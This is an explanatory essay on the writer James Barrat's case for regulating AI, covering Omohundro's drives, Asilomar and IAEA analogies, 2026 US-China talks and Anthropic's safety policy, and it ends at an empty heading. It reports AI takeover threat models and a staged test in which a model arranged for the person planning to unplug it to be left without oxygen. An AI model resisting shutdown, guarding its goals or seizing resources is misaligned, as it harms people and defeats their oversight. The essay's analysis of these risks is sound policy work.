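# James Barrat on AI regulation, oversight and slowing development

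## Why Barrat wants AI governed before it surpasses people

James Barrat is an American documentary filmmaker who has written two books on the dangers of artificial intelligence, *Our Final Invention* (2013) and *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In both, he warns that AI able to improve itself could escape human control. Barrat is not an AI researcher, and he readily says that most of the ideas came from other people. He has contributed years of interviews with people who build AI and a set of proposals for governing it. He wants independent oversight of AI developers, and he wants developers and countries to cooperate. By 2026 he also wanted work on advanced AI to stop until a regulator existed. These proposals rest on his argument that people have to learn to control very capable AI before anyone builds it, because they may get no chance to correct a mistake afterwards.

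Before his first book, Barrat spent about twenty years making films for National Geographic, the BBC, the History Channel and public television. His worry about AI goes back to 2000, when he spoke to three well-known futurists for a film about *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were relaxed about sharing the planet with intelligent machines, but the novelist Arthur C. Clarke was not. He told Barrat that "intelligence will win out," according to the biography published with Science Book a Day's 2013 interview. Barrat has repeated a version of Clarke's point ever since: people steer the future because they are the smartest creatures, so anything smarter would steer it instead.

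### The argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of those tasks. Barrat gives his shortest account of how the first leads to the second, and then to disaster, in *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, a Smithsonian magazine interview from the time of the first book. Machines already beat people at chess and navigation, he argues, and eventually some will beat people at AI research. Those machines can then improve themselves very quickly. They will pursue whatever goals they started with, and nearly any goal gives them reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Unless people have developed a science for understanding such machines by then, the machines will take control.

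The self-improvement step comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing. Good reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any person at every such activity would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage tend to drop its proviso, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good had also written that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He took this back in a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among his papers. Good now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because nobody could prevent the machines from taking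 over while countries were competing.

Barrat's *Our Final Invention* opens with a fictional AI, the Busy Child, that rewrites its own program every few minutes and becomes 3 percent more intelligent each time. At that rate its intelligence doubles about every 23 rewrites and grows a thousandfold in about 234, which fits the story's two-day timeline if each rewrite takes around twelve minutes. This result depends on the gain staying at 3 percent. If each gain were instead a twentieth smaller than the one before (3 percent, then 2.85, then 2.71), the AI would level off at about 1.8 times its starting intelligence. The story gives no reason to expect steady gains rather than shrinking ones, which is a real gap because Barrat's case for acting early relies heavily on speed.

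For the machines' behaviour Barrat relies on Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, uses "drives" for tendencies that will appear in advanced AI of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". The word suggests animal urges, but the reasoning is about means and ends. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, takes the case of a chess-playing robot. Suppose it always picks the action that leads to the most won games:

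- A better algorithm improves every future game, so rewriting its own code scores well.
- A change to its goal would mean fewer wins, so protecting the goal scores well.
- A robot that is off plays no chess, so allowing a shutdown scores very badly.
- More energy and computing power help it win, and nothing in the goal says whose they are.

Nobody programmed any of this in, and almost any other goal gives the same list.

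Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person will keep paying to travel in a circle and end up no better off. By the expected utility theorem, an agent can avoid such traps only by acting as if it gave every outcome o a value U(o) and chose the action a with the largest total of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes, where P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the action. Omohundro expects that a system able to inspect its own code will remove its inconsistencies and move towards this pattern.

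Barrat has sometimes overstated this argument. In a May 2026 public television interview, WXXI's *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming*, he said Omohundro had "proved mathematically" that AI will covet resources and resist being turned off. The theorem shows only that a consistent agent maximises something, without specifying what. An agent that valued switching off when asked above all else would be consistent, and it would switch off. The drives follow only if the goals people actually give machines leave out such things as switching off when asked. That assumption is plausible, but it makes the danger depend on design choices, which a regulator could in principle inspect.

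In a 2013 essay carried by the Oxford Martin School, the psychologist Gary Marcus called the same step a possible "hole" in Barrat's argument, because chess computers such as IBM's Deep Blue had shown no sign of trying to acquire resources. But he also acknowledged that machines' goals might change once they can reprogram themselves, so nobody can simply dismiss the risk. By 2026 Barrat could cite newer evidence. He told WXXI that experiments by Anthropic and others had found these traits in current AI, including a test in which a model arranged for the person planning to unplug it to be left without oxygen. He conceded that this was a "toy" version. Staged tests answer the point about Deep Blue but don't show how often a model would act this way in ordinary use.

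The last step is loss of control. Omohundro thinks it is hopeless to add restrictions to a capable system later, because the system will treat each barrier as a problem to solve. Barrat compares this to mice guarding a prisoner who outthinks them, however sincere and careful they are. Another problem is that nobody can understand how the finished system works. In *This Is What Happens When You Teach Machines*, an extract published by The Daily Beast, Barrat describes programs that evolve solutions their own programmers can't explain, and he considers each step towards inscrutability a step away from accountability. So he concludes in the 2013 book that the question of how a superintelligence would be disposed towards people "should be solved first".

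### Why the rules have to come first

Legislators write most safety laws after investigators have found out what caused an accident. Barrat told WXXI that the ethicist Wendell Wallach had hoped for a "chastening accident" in automation, one bad enough to change behaviour but small enough to survive. Barrat would welcome such an accident but doesn't expect one, because he thinks AI's serious failures will be "terminal". *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* describes a similar mechanism. People learned from the manageable harm caused by early, weak versions of cars and guns, but five years of AI progress in one year could skip the intermediate failures that would otherwise provoke regulation.

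This is slightly at odds with another of Barrat's claims. He told Smithsonian magazine that the new idea in his first book was that AI would cause accidents and crimes throughout its development toward human-level intelligence. If so, people will have many smaller failures to learn from. The two claims are compatible only if people can learn little about the late failures from the early ones, or if the last stage of development goes too fast for anyone to apply the lessons.

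The time available to set up AI governance depends on when AGI arrives. In Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat* (2017), Barrat said he had polled some AI makers several years earlier and that their mean date was 2045. His own estimate was about 2030, and he thought AGI might come as early as 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the inspection body he would like to copy for AI, was founded in 1957, 19 years after the discovery of fission. The same delay counted from 2017 would end in 2036, before the AI makers' mean date but after both of Barrat's.

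The 2045 figure is uncertain. Mills, in *AGI-11 survey*, describes a poll that Barrat ran with the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel after a 2011 conference, which may be the one he had in mind. Sixty people answered, out of more than 200 registrations, and they chose between date ranges. Nearly half said before 2030, so the median falls not long after that year. Calculating a mean from ranges takes some guesswork, and it would have to leave out anyone who chose "never", which was one of the options. People who attend a conference on AGI probably also expect it sooner than their colleagues do. Even so, 2045 was not an unusual estimate. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites a 2023 survey in which almost 3,000 AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047, a more demanding standard than AGI.

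Barrat's early date for AGI has passed, and he said in the May 2026 interview that nobody had yet created it. His 2030 estimate could still prove correct.

His other claim from 2017 matters more for governance than any of the dates. He called AGI "a landmark, not a stepping stone" and said people would probably pass it "at a thousand miles an hour". He reasoned that building AGI will probably require software that writes AI programs better than people can, and that superintelligence requires the same software. If he's right, legislatures will have no settled period of human-level AI in which to watch the technology and adjust the law. Rules would have to be in place before AGI, by the time machines take over AI research. But if the gains shrink with each round of self-improvement, as in the second version of the Busy Child arithmetic, the move from AGI to superintelligence could take years,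 and ordinary lawmaking might keep up.

Barrat has little faith in self-regulation, in which companies set and enforce their own safety rules, and he expects the profit motive to encourage haste. In *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the 2025 book, Barrat asks for "strong oversight, regulations, and a commitment to transparency". In this debate, frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A pause is a temporary halt to training more powerful systems, whether companies choose it or governments impose it.

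### The comparison with nuclear fission

Barrat calls AI a dual-use technology, one that can do great good or great harm, and he usually compares it to nuclear fission, which can light cities or burn them. "With advanced AI, we're in the 1930s right now," he wrote in 2013, adding that people were unlikely to survive if AI arrived as abruptly as fission had. In the 2017 interview he said that scientists of the 1920s and 30s looked forward to free energy, but governments made weapons instead, and a fifty-year arms race followed. He thought the world would have been better off if the work hadn't been secret. His dates are loose, since nobody discovered fission until December 1938, but his point about secrecy holds, because most people first heard of the technology when a bomb destroyed Hiroshima.

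The comparison with nuclear fission is a poor guide to controlling AI. Bomb-grade uranium and plutonium are scarce and take large plants to make, and inspectors can weigh them and check the result against records. A trained AI model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy without removing the original, and no inspector can be sure of having found every copy. Barrat came close to saying this when he told WXXI that AI would end up spread across "a bazillion data centers", beyond anyone's power to shut down, and that people can clean up after an atom bomb within a few generations but could never clean up after AI. Both remarks make AI sound worse than fission, but they also weaken the case for the nuclear model of inspection he recommends. The comparison works better for hardware, because the data centres that train the largest models are big, expensive and possible to count. Inspectors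 could do a good deal there before a model exists and much less once copies have spread, which is at least consistent with his insistence on acting early.

### The experts who disagreed

The obvious reply in 2013 was that the people who knew most about AI weren't worried. Seth Baum, who had surveyed AGI researchers in 2009, raised it in a friendly review of the first book, Scientific American's *Our Final Invention*. Baum disclosed that he knew Barrat and was an unpaid adviser to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group that features heavily in the book. Most AI researchers, Baum wrote, dismissed the idea of an AI takeover, and even the small band working on AGI disagreed about what would happen and when. Barrat's own poll points the same way: about 85 percent of his respondents expected AGI to benefit humankind. (It was a true-or-false question, so someone who saw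 a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe could still have answered "true".)

Baum wasn't convinced that Barrat was right, but he argued that with stakes this high, "even an outside chance" deserves serious attention. He rated a major AI event as much more probable than a major asteroid impact, which NASA already took seriously. He also argued that people couldn't wait until AI got out of hand and then fight it, so they had to "get it right ahead of time".

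This seems a sound argument for research and public attention, which are inexpensive, but a much weaker one for expensive measures. To justify halting an industry, a government needs some idea of how large the chance is and what the halt would cost, and "not negligible" doesn't settle either. Baum also found the book weak on this point, counting only about half a chapter on what anyone could do.

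The first step of Barrat's argument has since become much less speculative. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, judges AI systems good enough to automate a major component of AI research and development. He cites measurements by the evaluation group METR showing that the longest tasks AI completes about half the time rose from about 30 seconds of human working time in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. Choosing and carrying out an open-ended research project is harder. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports on two trials in 2026 in which AI agents took on the central question of an unpublished paper, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

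## His proposals for a developers' conference and an international body

Barrat made his two most specific proposals in the Smithsonian magazine interview, when his first book was new. He wanted AI developers to hold a conference like the one at Asilomar, California, where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. He also wanted a permanent body, "something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but in partnership with corporations". He gave each idea only a few sentences, so the best way to judge them is to look at how the Asilomar conference and the agency have worked.

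### What the biologists did at Asilomar

The controversy began in 1971, when Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing to combine genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with genes from bacteria. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object because the bacterium, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Barrat makes a similar comparison for AI. Berg's group made the combined DNA in 1972 but held back from putting it into bacteria.

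A year later a new technique made it easy to join DNA from any two organisms, and worried researchers asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards. Berg chaired the resulting committee. In July 1974 it published a letter asking scientists to voluntarily put off certain experiments and hold an international meeting early the next year. The committee conceded in the letter, reproduced in NIH's *Session I Keynote Baltimore* (2022), that its concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that everyone still complied, including scientists who disagreed with the letter.

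About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 to decide whether the work could resume. They agreed that it could, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged riskier. The precautions were both physical, such as restricted laboratories, and biological, such as strains of *E. coli* that supposedly couldn't survive in the wild. They also listed a few experiments that nobody should do. Official US guidelines followed in July 1976, as Quartz notes, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, made compliance a condition of its grants. The rules loosened as evidence came in, and by 2015 they restricted very little.

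### How far Asilomar fits AI

Barrat summed up the biologists' rules as "don't track the DNA out on your shoes." He told Smithsonian magazine that thanks to these rules, the world has genetically modified crops and promising gene therapy, and as far as anyone knows there were no accidents. He has a point about the benefits, since a halt of some months followed by strict rules plainly didn't cripple the field.

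The point about accidents is much weaker. Scientists now widely agree that the research was fairly safe, so there would probably have been few accidents even without the rules. Grace also reports that the weakened bacteria, one of the main precautions, were hardier than their designers believed, so they would have given less protection than planned if the danger had been real.

Her study includes a thought experiment that applies more strongly to AI. Suppose dangerous organisms escape from laboratories about once a month, and safety rules halve the rate. The rules halve the harm if each escape causes a brief stomach ache, but if the first escape destroys civilisation, they only delay that by about a month. Barrat expects serious AI failures to be more like the escape that destroys civilisation, so by his own argument a conference that only made accidents rarer would have to make them very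 rare.

The biologists also had several advantages. Their field was small, they were worried about experiments they could already do, and one agency paid for most of the work. Barrat wanted Google and IBM to take part, and those companies pay for their own research. Companies had no duty to follow the DNA guidelines, yet Grace found that they followed them more rigorously than most academic laboratories, because they had strong incentives to and more money for safety. So commercial interests need not ruin such an agreement, although following a laboratory rule costs a company much less than giving up its most valuable product.

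Asilomar is a little odd as a model for someone with as little faith in self-regulation as Barrat. The scientists there wrote the rules for their own work, and many of them wanted to head off legislation. Berg noticed that they could see the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, and Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore thought that sticking to scientific questions was essential to the meeting's success. A low point of Barrat's research was realising that the most advanced AI would go into weapons, a subject that an AI conference on the same plan would have to leave out.

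The best defence of the model is that the biologists were under outside pressure. On the last night of Asilomar, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt someone. His talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day. The NIH then gave those recommendations some force through its grants. If outside pressure is what made Asilomar work, Barrat's proposal needs a funder or a legislature behind it, and he didn't suggest one for the conference.

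AI scientists had already met at Asilomar in February 2009 and debated limits on their research, according to Gizmodo's *Specter of Deadly A.I. Looms In Wake of Invite-Only Asilomar Conference*. The better-known meeting came in 2017, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with dangerous technologies, gathered researchers there and published the 23 Asilomar AI principles. One principle is that teams building AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Nothing suggests that the organisers took the idea for the meeting from Barrat, and the 1975 Asilomar meeting was already a famous precedent.

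The principles had much less effect on daily work than the DNA rules, because no single funder could impose them on the whole field. The biologists also stopped their work before they met, whereas the institute called for a pause six years after publishing its principles. Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that the institute copied some of the original conference's faults, including an invitation-only meeting at which experts settled the terms. This criticism applies equally to Barrat's plan for a meeting of AI developers, in which the public's only role is to apply pressure from outside.

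### An atomic energy agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they don't divert it to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material. Inspectors measure it, compare the results with the country's records, and leave cameras and seals behind. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The agency can't use force, and it couldn't stop North Korea, which expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

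Barrat told Smithsonian magazine that a public-private partnership should "bring A.I.-makers together to share ideas about security", but he mentioned no declarations, inspections or penalties. The World Association of Nuclear Operators fits his description better. Through it, power companies review one another's plants and share lessons from accidents. Operators founded it in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, but if Barrat is right about AI, its developers need to act before a comparable disaster.

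Barrat did mention one idea that such a partnership might share, the "scaffolding" approach proposed by Steve Omohundro, the computer scientist behind the "drives" argument. Developers would first build an AI that they could prove to be safe. That AI would help build a more capable successor and make sure it was safe too, and the successor would do the same. The proof is essential because errors accumulate along the chain. If each generation had a 99 percent chance of passing its safety on to the next, the chance of fifty generations without a failure would be only about 60 percent. Nobody had such a proof for a capable AI in 2013, so the partnership would have had to develop the method before sharing it.

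Later calls for an IAEA for AI have mostly asked for a stronger body than Barrat did. In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need one for superintelligence, with power to inspect systems and require audits. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* goes further and proposes an international agreement to halt that development. It is a talk about a treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were drafting. The speaker acknowledges that some of the verification methods may not work and that political will is in doubt, but argues that governance on this scale has precedents.

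### Secrets and public pressure

Barrat saw two obvious obstacles. He told Smithsonian magazine that Google and IBM wouldn't want to share their secrets, and that the US Department of Defense wouldn't want to open its laboratories to China or Israel, or those countries to open theirs to the US. In a passage from his 2013 book, collected in Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*, he compares the race for superintelligence to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War "without any commonsense brakes". Because the work is secret, nobody knows who is ahead, so everybody assumes that somebody else is and hurries. A body that only told each developer how far the others had got might ease this pressure a little, but it could also reveal a real lead and make those behind hurry more.

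Barrat didn't use the IAEA's partial answer to the first obstacle. The agency's agreements with countries oblige it to protect any commercial secrets its inspectors learn. An AI developer could likewise open its systems to a confidential inspector without showing them to competitors. Barrat asked for "openness", which doesn't distinguish disclosure to an inspector from disclosure to everyone. Public disclosure could be dangerous, because a published method for making AI more capable would help careless developers as much as careful ones.

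The IAEA is little help as a model for overseeing military laboratories, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons programmes outside the agency's inspections. American and Soviet inspectors gained access to each other's missile bases only in 1988, under a separate treaty that the two governments reached after four decades of hostility. Missiles are also much easier to count than copies of a computer program.

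Barrat's answer to both obstacles was that "public awareness has to push policy towards openness". He also told Mountain Beltway in 2017 that if enough people are informed, they will force businesses to build AI with safety in mind and vote for measures that promote responsible development. The DNA story offers some evidence for this. Fredrickson writes that town meetings, state legislatures and Congress argued for about five years after Asilomar over whether and how the research should go on. Berg thought letting reporters into the conference helped it succeed, because it didn't look like a secretive meeting that imposed its conclusions on everyone else.

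Public pressure can probably get a disclosure law passed in a democracy, but it seems far too weak to open defence laboratories. Voters can't demand access to a programme they don't know exists, and American voters have no influence over a Chinese one. Barrat also gave reasons to doubt that the pressure would build. He blamed part of the inaction on normalcy bias, the tendency to carry on as usual in the face of a coming disaster, and he thought films in which people always defeat the robots had "inoculated" audiences against real concern. His plan requires the public to overcome both in time, as well as an agreement between governments that the public can't supply.

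### What his critics wanted instead

Two sympathetic readers of the 2013 book thought it offered too little on solutions. Seth Baum wrote in his review that people can either design safe AI or refrain from designing dangerous AI. He considered the first a huge technical and philosophical challenge, and agreed with Barrat that dangerous AI was easier to build and so likely to come first. He therefore wanted measures to prevent people from building it, and thought them possible because "it's in no one's interest for humanity to get destroyed". As a possible first step, he suggested a ban on high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares faster than people can follow.

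Baum is right that a conference and an exchange of ideas alone would not stop anyone from building anything. But a shared interest in survival doesn't guarantee restraint, because each developer can agree that a catastrophe would be terrible and still believe that its own system is safe, as Berg's colleagues believed of their experiments. A trading ban would do little about superintelligence, but it would at least test whether governments can give up a profitable use of software.

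Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, feared the book would leave readers feeling hopeless, and he wanted more technical research on making AI safe. His criticism exposes a gap in the partnership proposal, because developers can't share safety methods that nobody has invented. Barrat praised the institute's work in the Smithsonian interview, so he wasn't hostile to such research. But technical research can't make a rival company or country use the results, so it would support an international agreement, not replace one.

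International coordination doesn't seem to be a main theme of Barrat's 2025 book. In his summary of the book, Barrat describes companies and governments racing to build AGI because whoever gets there first could "set the rules for everyone else", but he doesn't name an international body to provide the oversight he asks for. None of the chapter titles mentions international coordination either, though the chapters themselves may discuss it.

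### The international talks of 2026

Governments have begun to discuss some of what Barrat wanted, for reasons of their own. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had talked about AI safeguards once in 2026 before their September meeting at the White House, but had signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The meeting produced an agreement to hold a dialogue on AI, with what CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes as a safety channel. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A treaty on superintelligence has to define the point at which its limits apply, which will be harder if the same word also covers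 ordinary chatbots.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. The day after the meeting, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

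The understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI concerns one of Barrat's oldest worries. He was warning about killer drones "without humans in the loop" when his first book came out. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. It would also be very hard to check, because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but can't show whether a person or a program will decide to launch.

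Britain has the more detailed plan. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes to agree during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
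- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second aim resembles Barrat's proposed exchange of ideas about security, and the third goes further, towards the inspections he left out. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The announcement mentions no international penalties for a developer or country that ignores them. Britain intends to seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

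The plan needs the United States and China to take part, as *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues. A separate analysis by Chatham House, the London think tank, describes cooperation on AI as "near impossible" at present, partly because the United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and has no incentive to constrain them. A lasting system may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing would hurt politicians more than acting. For Barrat that would be far too late, unless the crisis were a frightening but survivable accident, which he would welcome but doesn't expect.

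## Why he expects neither companies nor governments to restrain themselves

Barrat doesn't trust AI developers to slow down when the risks grow, mainly because their product is so valuable. In November 2013 he told Science Book a Day that human-level intelligence at the price of a computer would be "the hottest commodity in the history of the world". He repeated the point to Smithsonian magazine in 2014, adding that profit was the main motive for the race to build it. He asked readers to imagine thousands of PhD-quality brains working around the clock on medicines and weapons, and wondered who wouldn't want to buy them.

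In April 2015 Barrat wrote a HuffPost article about the warnings that Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and others had given. Hawking had asked whether the experts were doing everything they could to get the best outcome. Barrat answered that they were not, because with few exceptions they were developing products rather than exploring safety. Forecasters expected AI to create trillions of dollars in value within a decade, and he wanted "some fraction" of that to pay for research on the ethics and control of autonomous machines. In another article from about the same time, *What Do Bhopal And Chernobyl Have To Do With Artificial Intelligence?*, he asked for a fraction of the profits to set up ethical oversight.

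He didn't say how large the fraction should be or who would collect it. Even 1 percent of one trillion dollars is $10 billion, a thousand times what Elon Musk gave to AI safety research that January. A company that paid voluntarily would have less to spend on products than a rival that didn't, but a levy on every company would put none at a disadvantage. So his request makes more sense as a tax than as an appeal to conscience, although he didn't call it a tax.

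By 2017 he was citing a McKinsey forecast that AI and automation would create $10 trillion to $25 trillion of value by 2025. He told Mountain Beltway that this "almost ensures" that companies will develop AI "with haste, not stewardship". His argument depends on a lack of rules as well as on the money. Airliners and medicines are valuable too, but their makers put up with years of testing because regulators won't let them sell anything untested. Barrat drew much the same comparison for WXXI in May 2026, when he complained that cars, aircraft and even electric toys have to pass safety tests but AI doesn't.

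He has never claimed that developers are ignorant of the danger. In 2013 he said that the researchers he had interviewed knew the safety issues "better than anyone", and in 2014 that people who program AI wanted to help come up with safeguards. This is compatible with his complaint in HuffPost if researchers' wishes have little effect on the work their employers pay them to do. An argument about incentives is more convincing because it doesn't require anyone to have bad motives. He partly abandoned that argument in the WXXI interview, where he said that people such as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, seem to think getting a lot of money matters more than saving the species. He gave no evidence about Altman's motives.

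### Rivals, secrets and military money

Competition would make developers hurry even if they didn't care about money. Roger Dearnaley gives an example in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if the company builds it quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would raise the chance of disaster from 20 to 40 percent, so the company carries on. Every company can make this calculation about itself, but they can't all be the safest. They would all be better off stopping together, but no company can bring that about alone.

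The Kirkus review of Barrat's 2025 book describes this kind of race between OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have released unpredictable models without fully understanding the risks. In his summary of the book, Barrat quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying "we have absolutely no idea how it works" and that people are giving it their credit cards and bank accounts anyway. Not knowing how a product works isn't always a reason to withhold it, because people can learn from experience what it does. They took aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out its mechanism. But people have to survive the bad results to learn from them, and Barrat doubts they would with very capable AI.

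He also blames secrecy. In 2017 he told Mountain Beltway that many "stealth companies" were developing AI out of sight to protect their intellectual property. Secrecy prevents outsiders from noticing if a developer is careless.

Barrat also gave military funding as an explanation. In 2014 he said that many AI makers won contracts from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and didn't want to raise issues "they consider political". He named none of them, and this explanation seems weaker now. Barrat admitted to WXXI that he had been wrong to expect the government, perhaps the National Security Agency, to reach AGI before private companies. Companies funded by investors and customers have less reason to worry about offending DARPA.

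By 2026 he was also alleging something close to regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it should control. "The rich guys have bought the regulators," he told WXXI, and he said Congress was in the pocket of the big AI companies. He offered no examples. Capture can also take the opposite form, when large companies welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, the AI company he runs, has been accused of regulatory capture for advocating regulation. If both opposing and supporting rules count as evidence of capture, we can't infer much from a company's position, and it is more useful to look at what the rules would do.

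The American government has not always acted as if the companies controlled it. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June 2026, a month after Barrat's interview, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. Still, the partnership with corporations that Barrat proposed in 2014 would be especially vulnerable to capture, because the companies would help run the body meant to oversee them.

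### What Anthropic did in 2026

Anthropic is a useful test of Barrat's argument because it has emphasized safety more than most of its competitors. In September 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for models that reached certain levels of ability, such as being able to help make biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. For much of its safety work, it now sets public goals and grades its own progress towards them.

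Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests were often inconclusive about whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company also couldn't provide the strictest safeguards alone, and RAND researchers had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". According to Semafor, an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered any AI company's safety commitments worthless.

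This is strong evidence for Barrat's view, though it points to competition more than greed. But the old policy did achieve something. Anthropic says it built filters against chemical and biological misuse to comply with the policy, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. It also says the principles behind these frameworks helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could sustain and gave up the promise that might have forced it to stop. If that is typical, self-regulation can produce useful precautions but probably not a halt.

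Outside reviewers have since examined some of Anthropic's work. In its August 2026 risk report, the company judged the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers don't want, to be low. The evaluation group METR gave its opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because Anthropic's models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

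Anthropic let METR publish this criticism without redactions, which a company determined to hide its weaknesses would have been unlikely to do. But Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review. Readers can't infer much from published reviews if the company can block the ones it dislikes, so this arrangement falls short of the independent oversight Barrat wants.

In November METR published two more reviews, after seeing much more of Anthropic's private data than before. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative,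 saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a reasonable safety precaution, but it also protects Anthropic's commercial lead. The public can't tell which purpose mattered more, so Barrat's complaint about secrecy is hard to settle from outside.

The best evidence against Barrat's view of companies came on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model to improve its security and alignment. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, and no incident forced it. Amodei called it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

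Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, which models the pace of AI development, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 8 to 12 hours for each week of delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thought this was a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over AI research, postponing the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

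The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown to braking from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe course was to stop. After the new essay, Häggström (2026) changed the slower speed from 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

Barrat seems right that companies won't restrain themselves for long while their rivals carry on, though he is wrong if he means that they never do. Amodei wants legislation that would bind every developer, including a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. But he rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

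### The governments he would have to rely on

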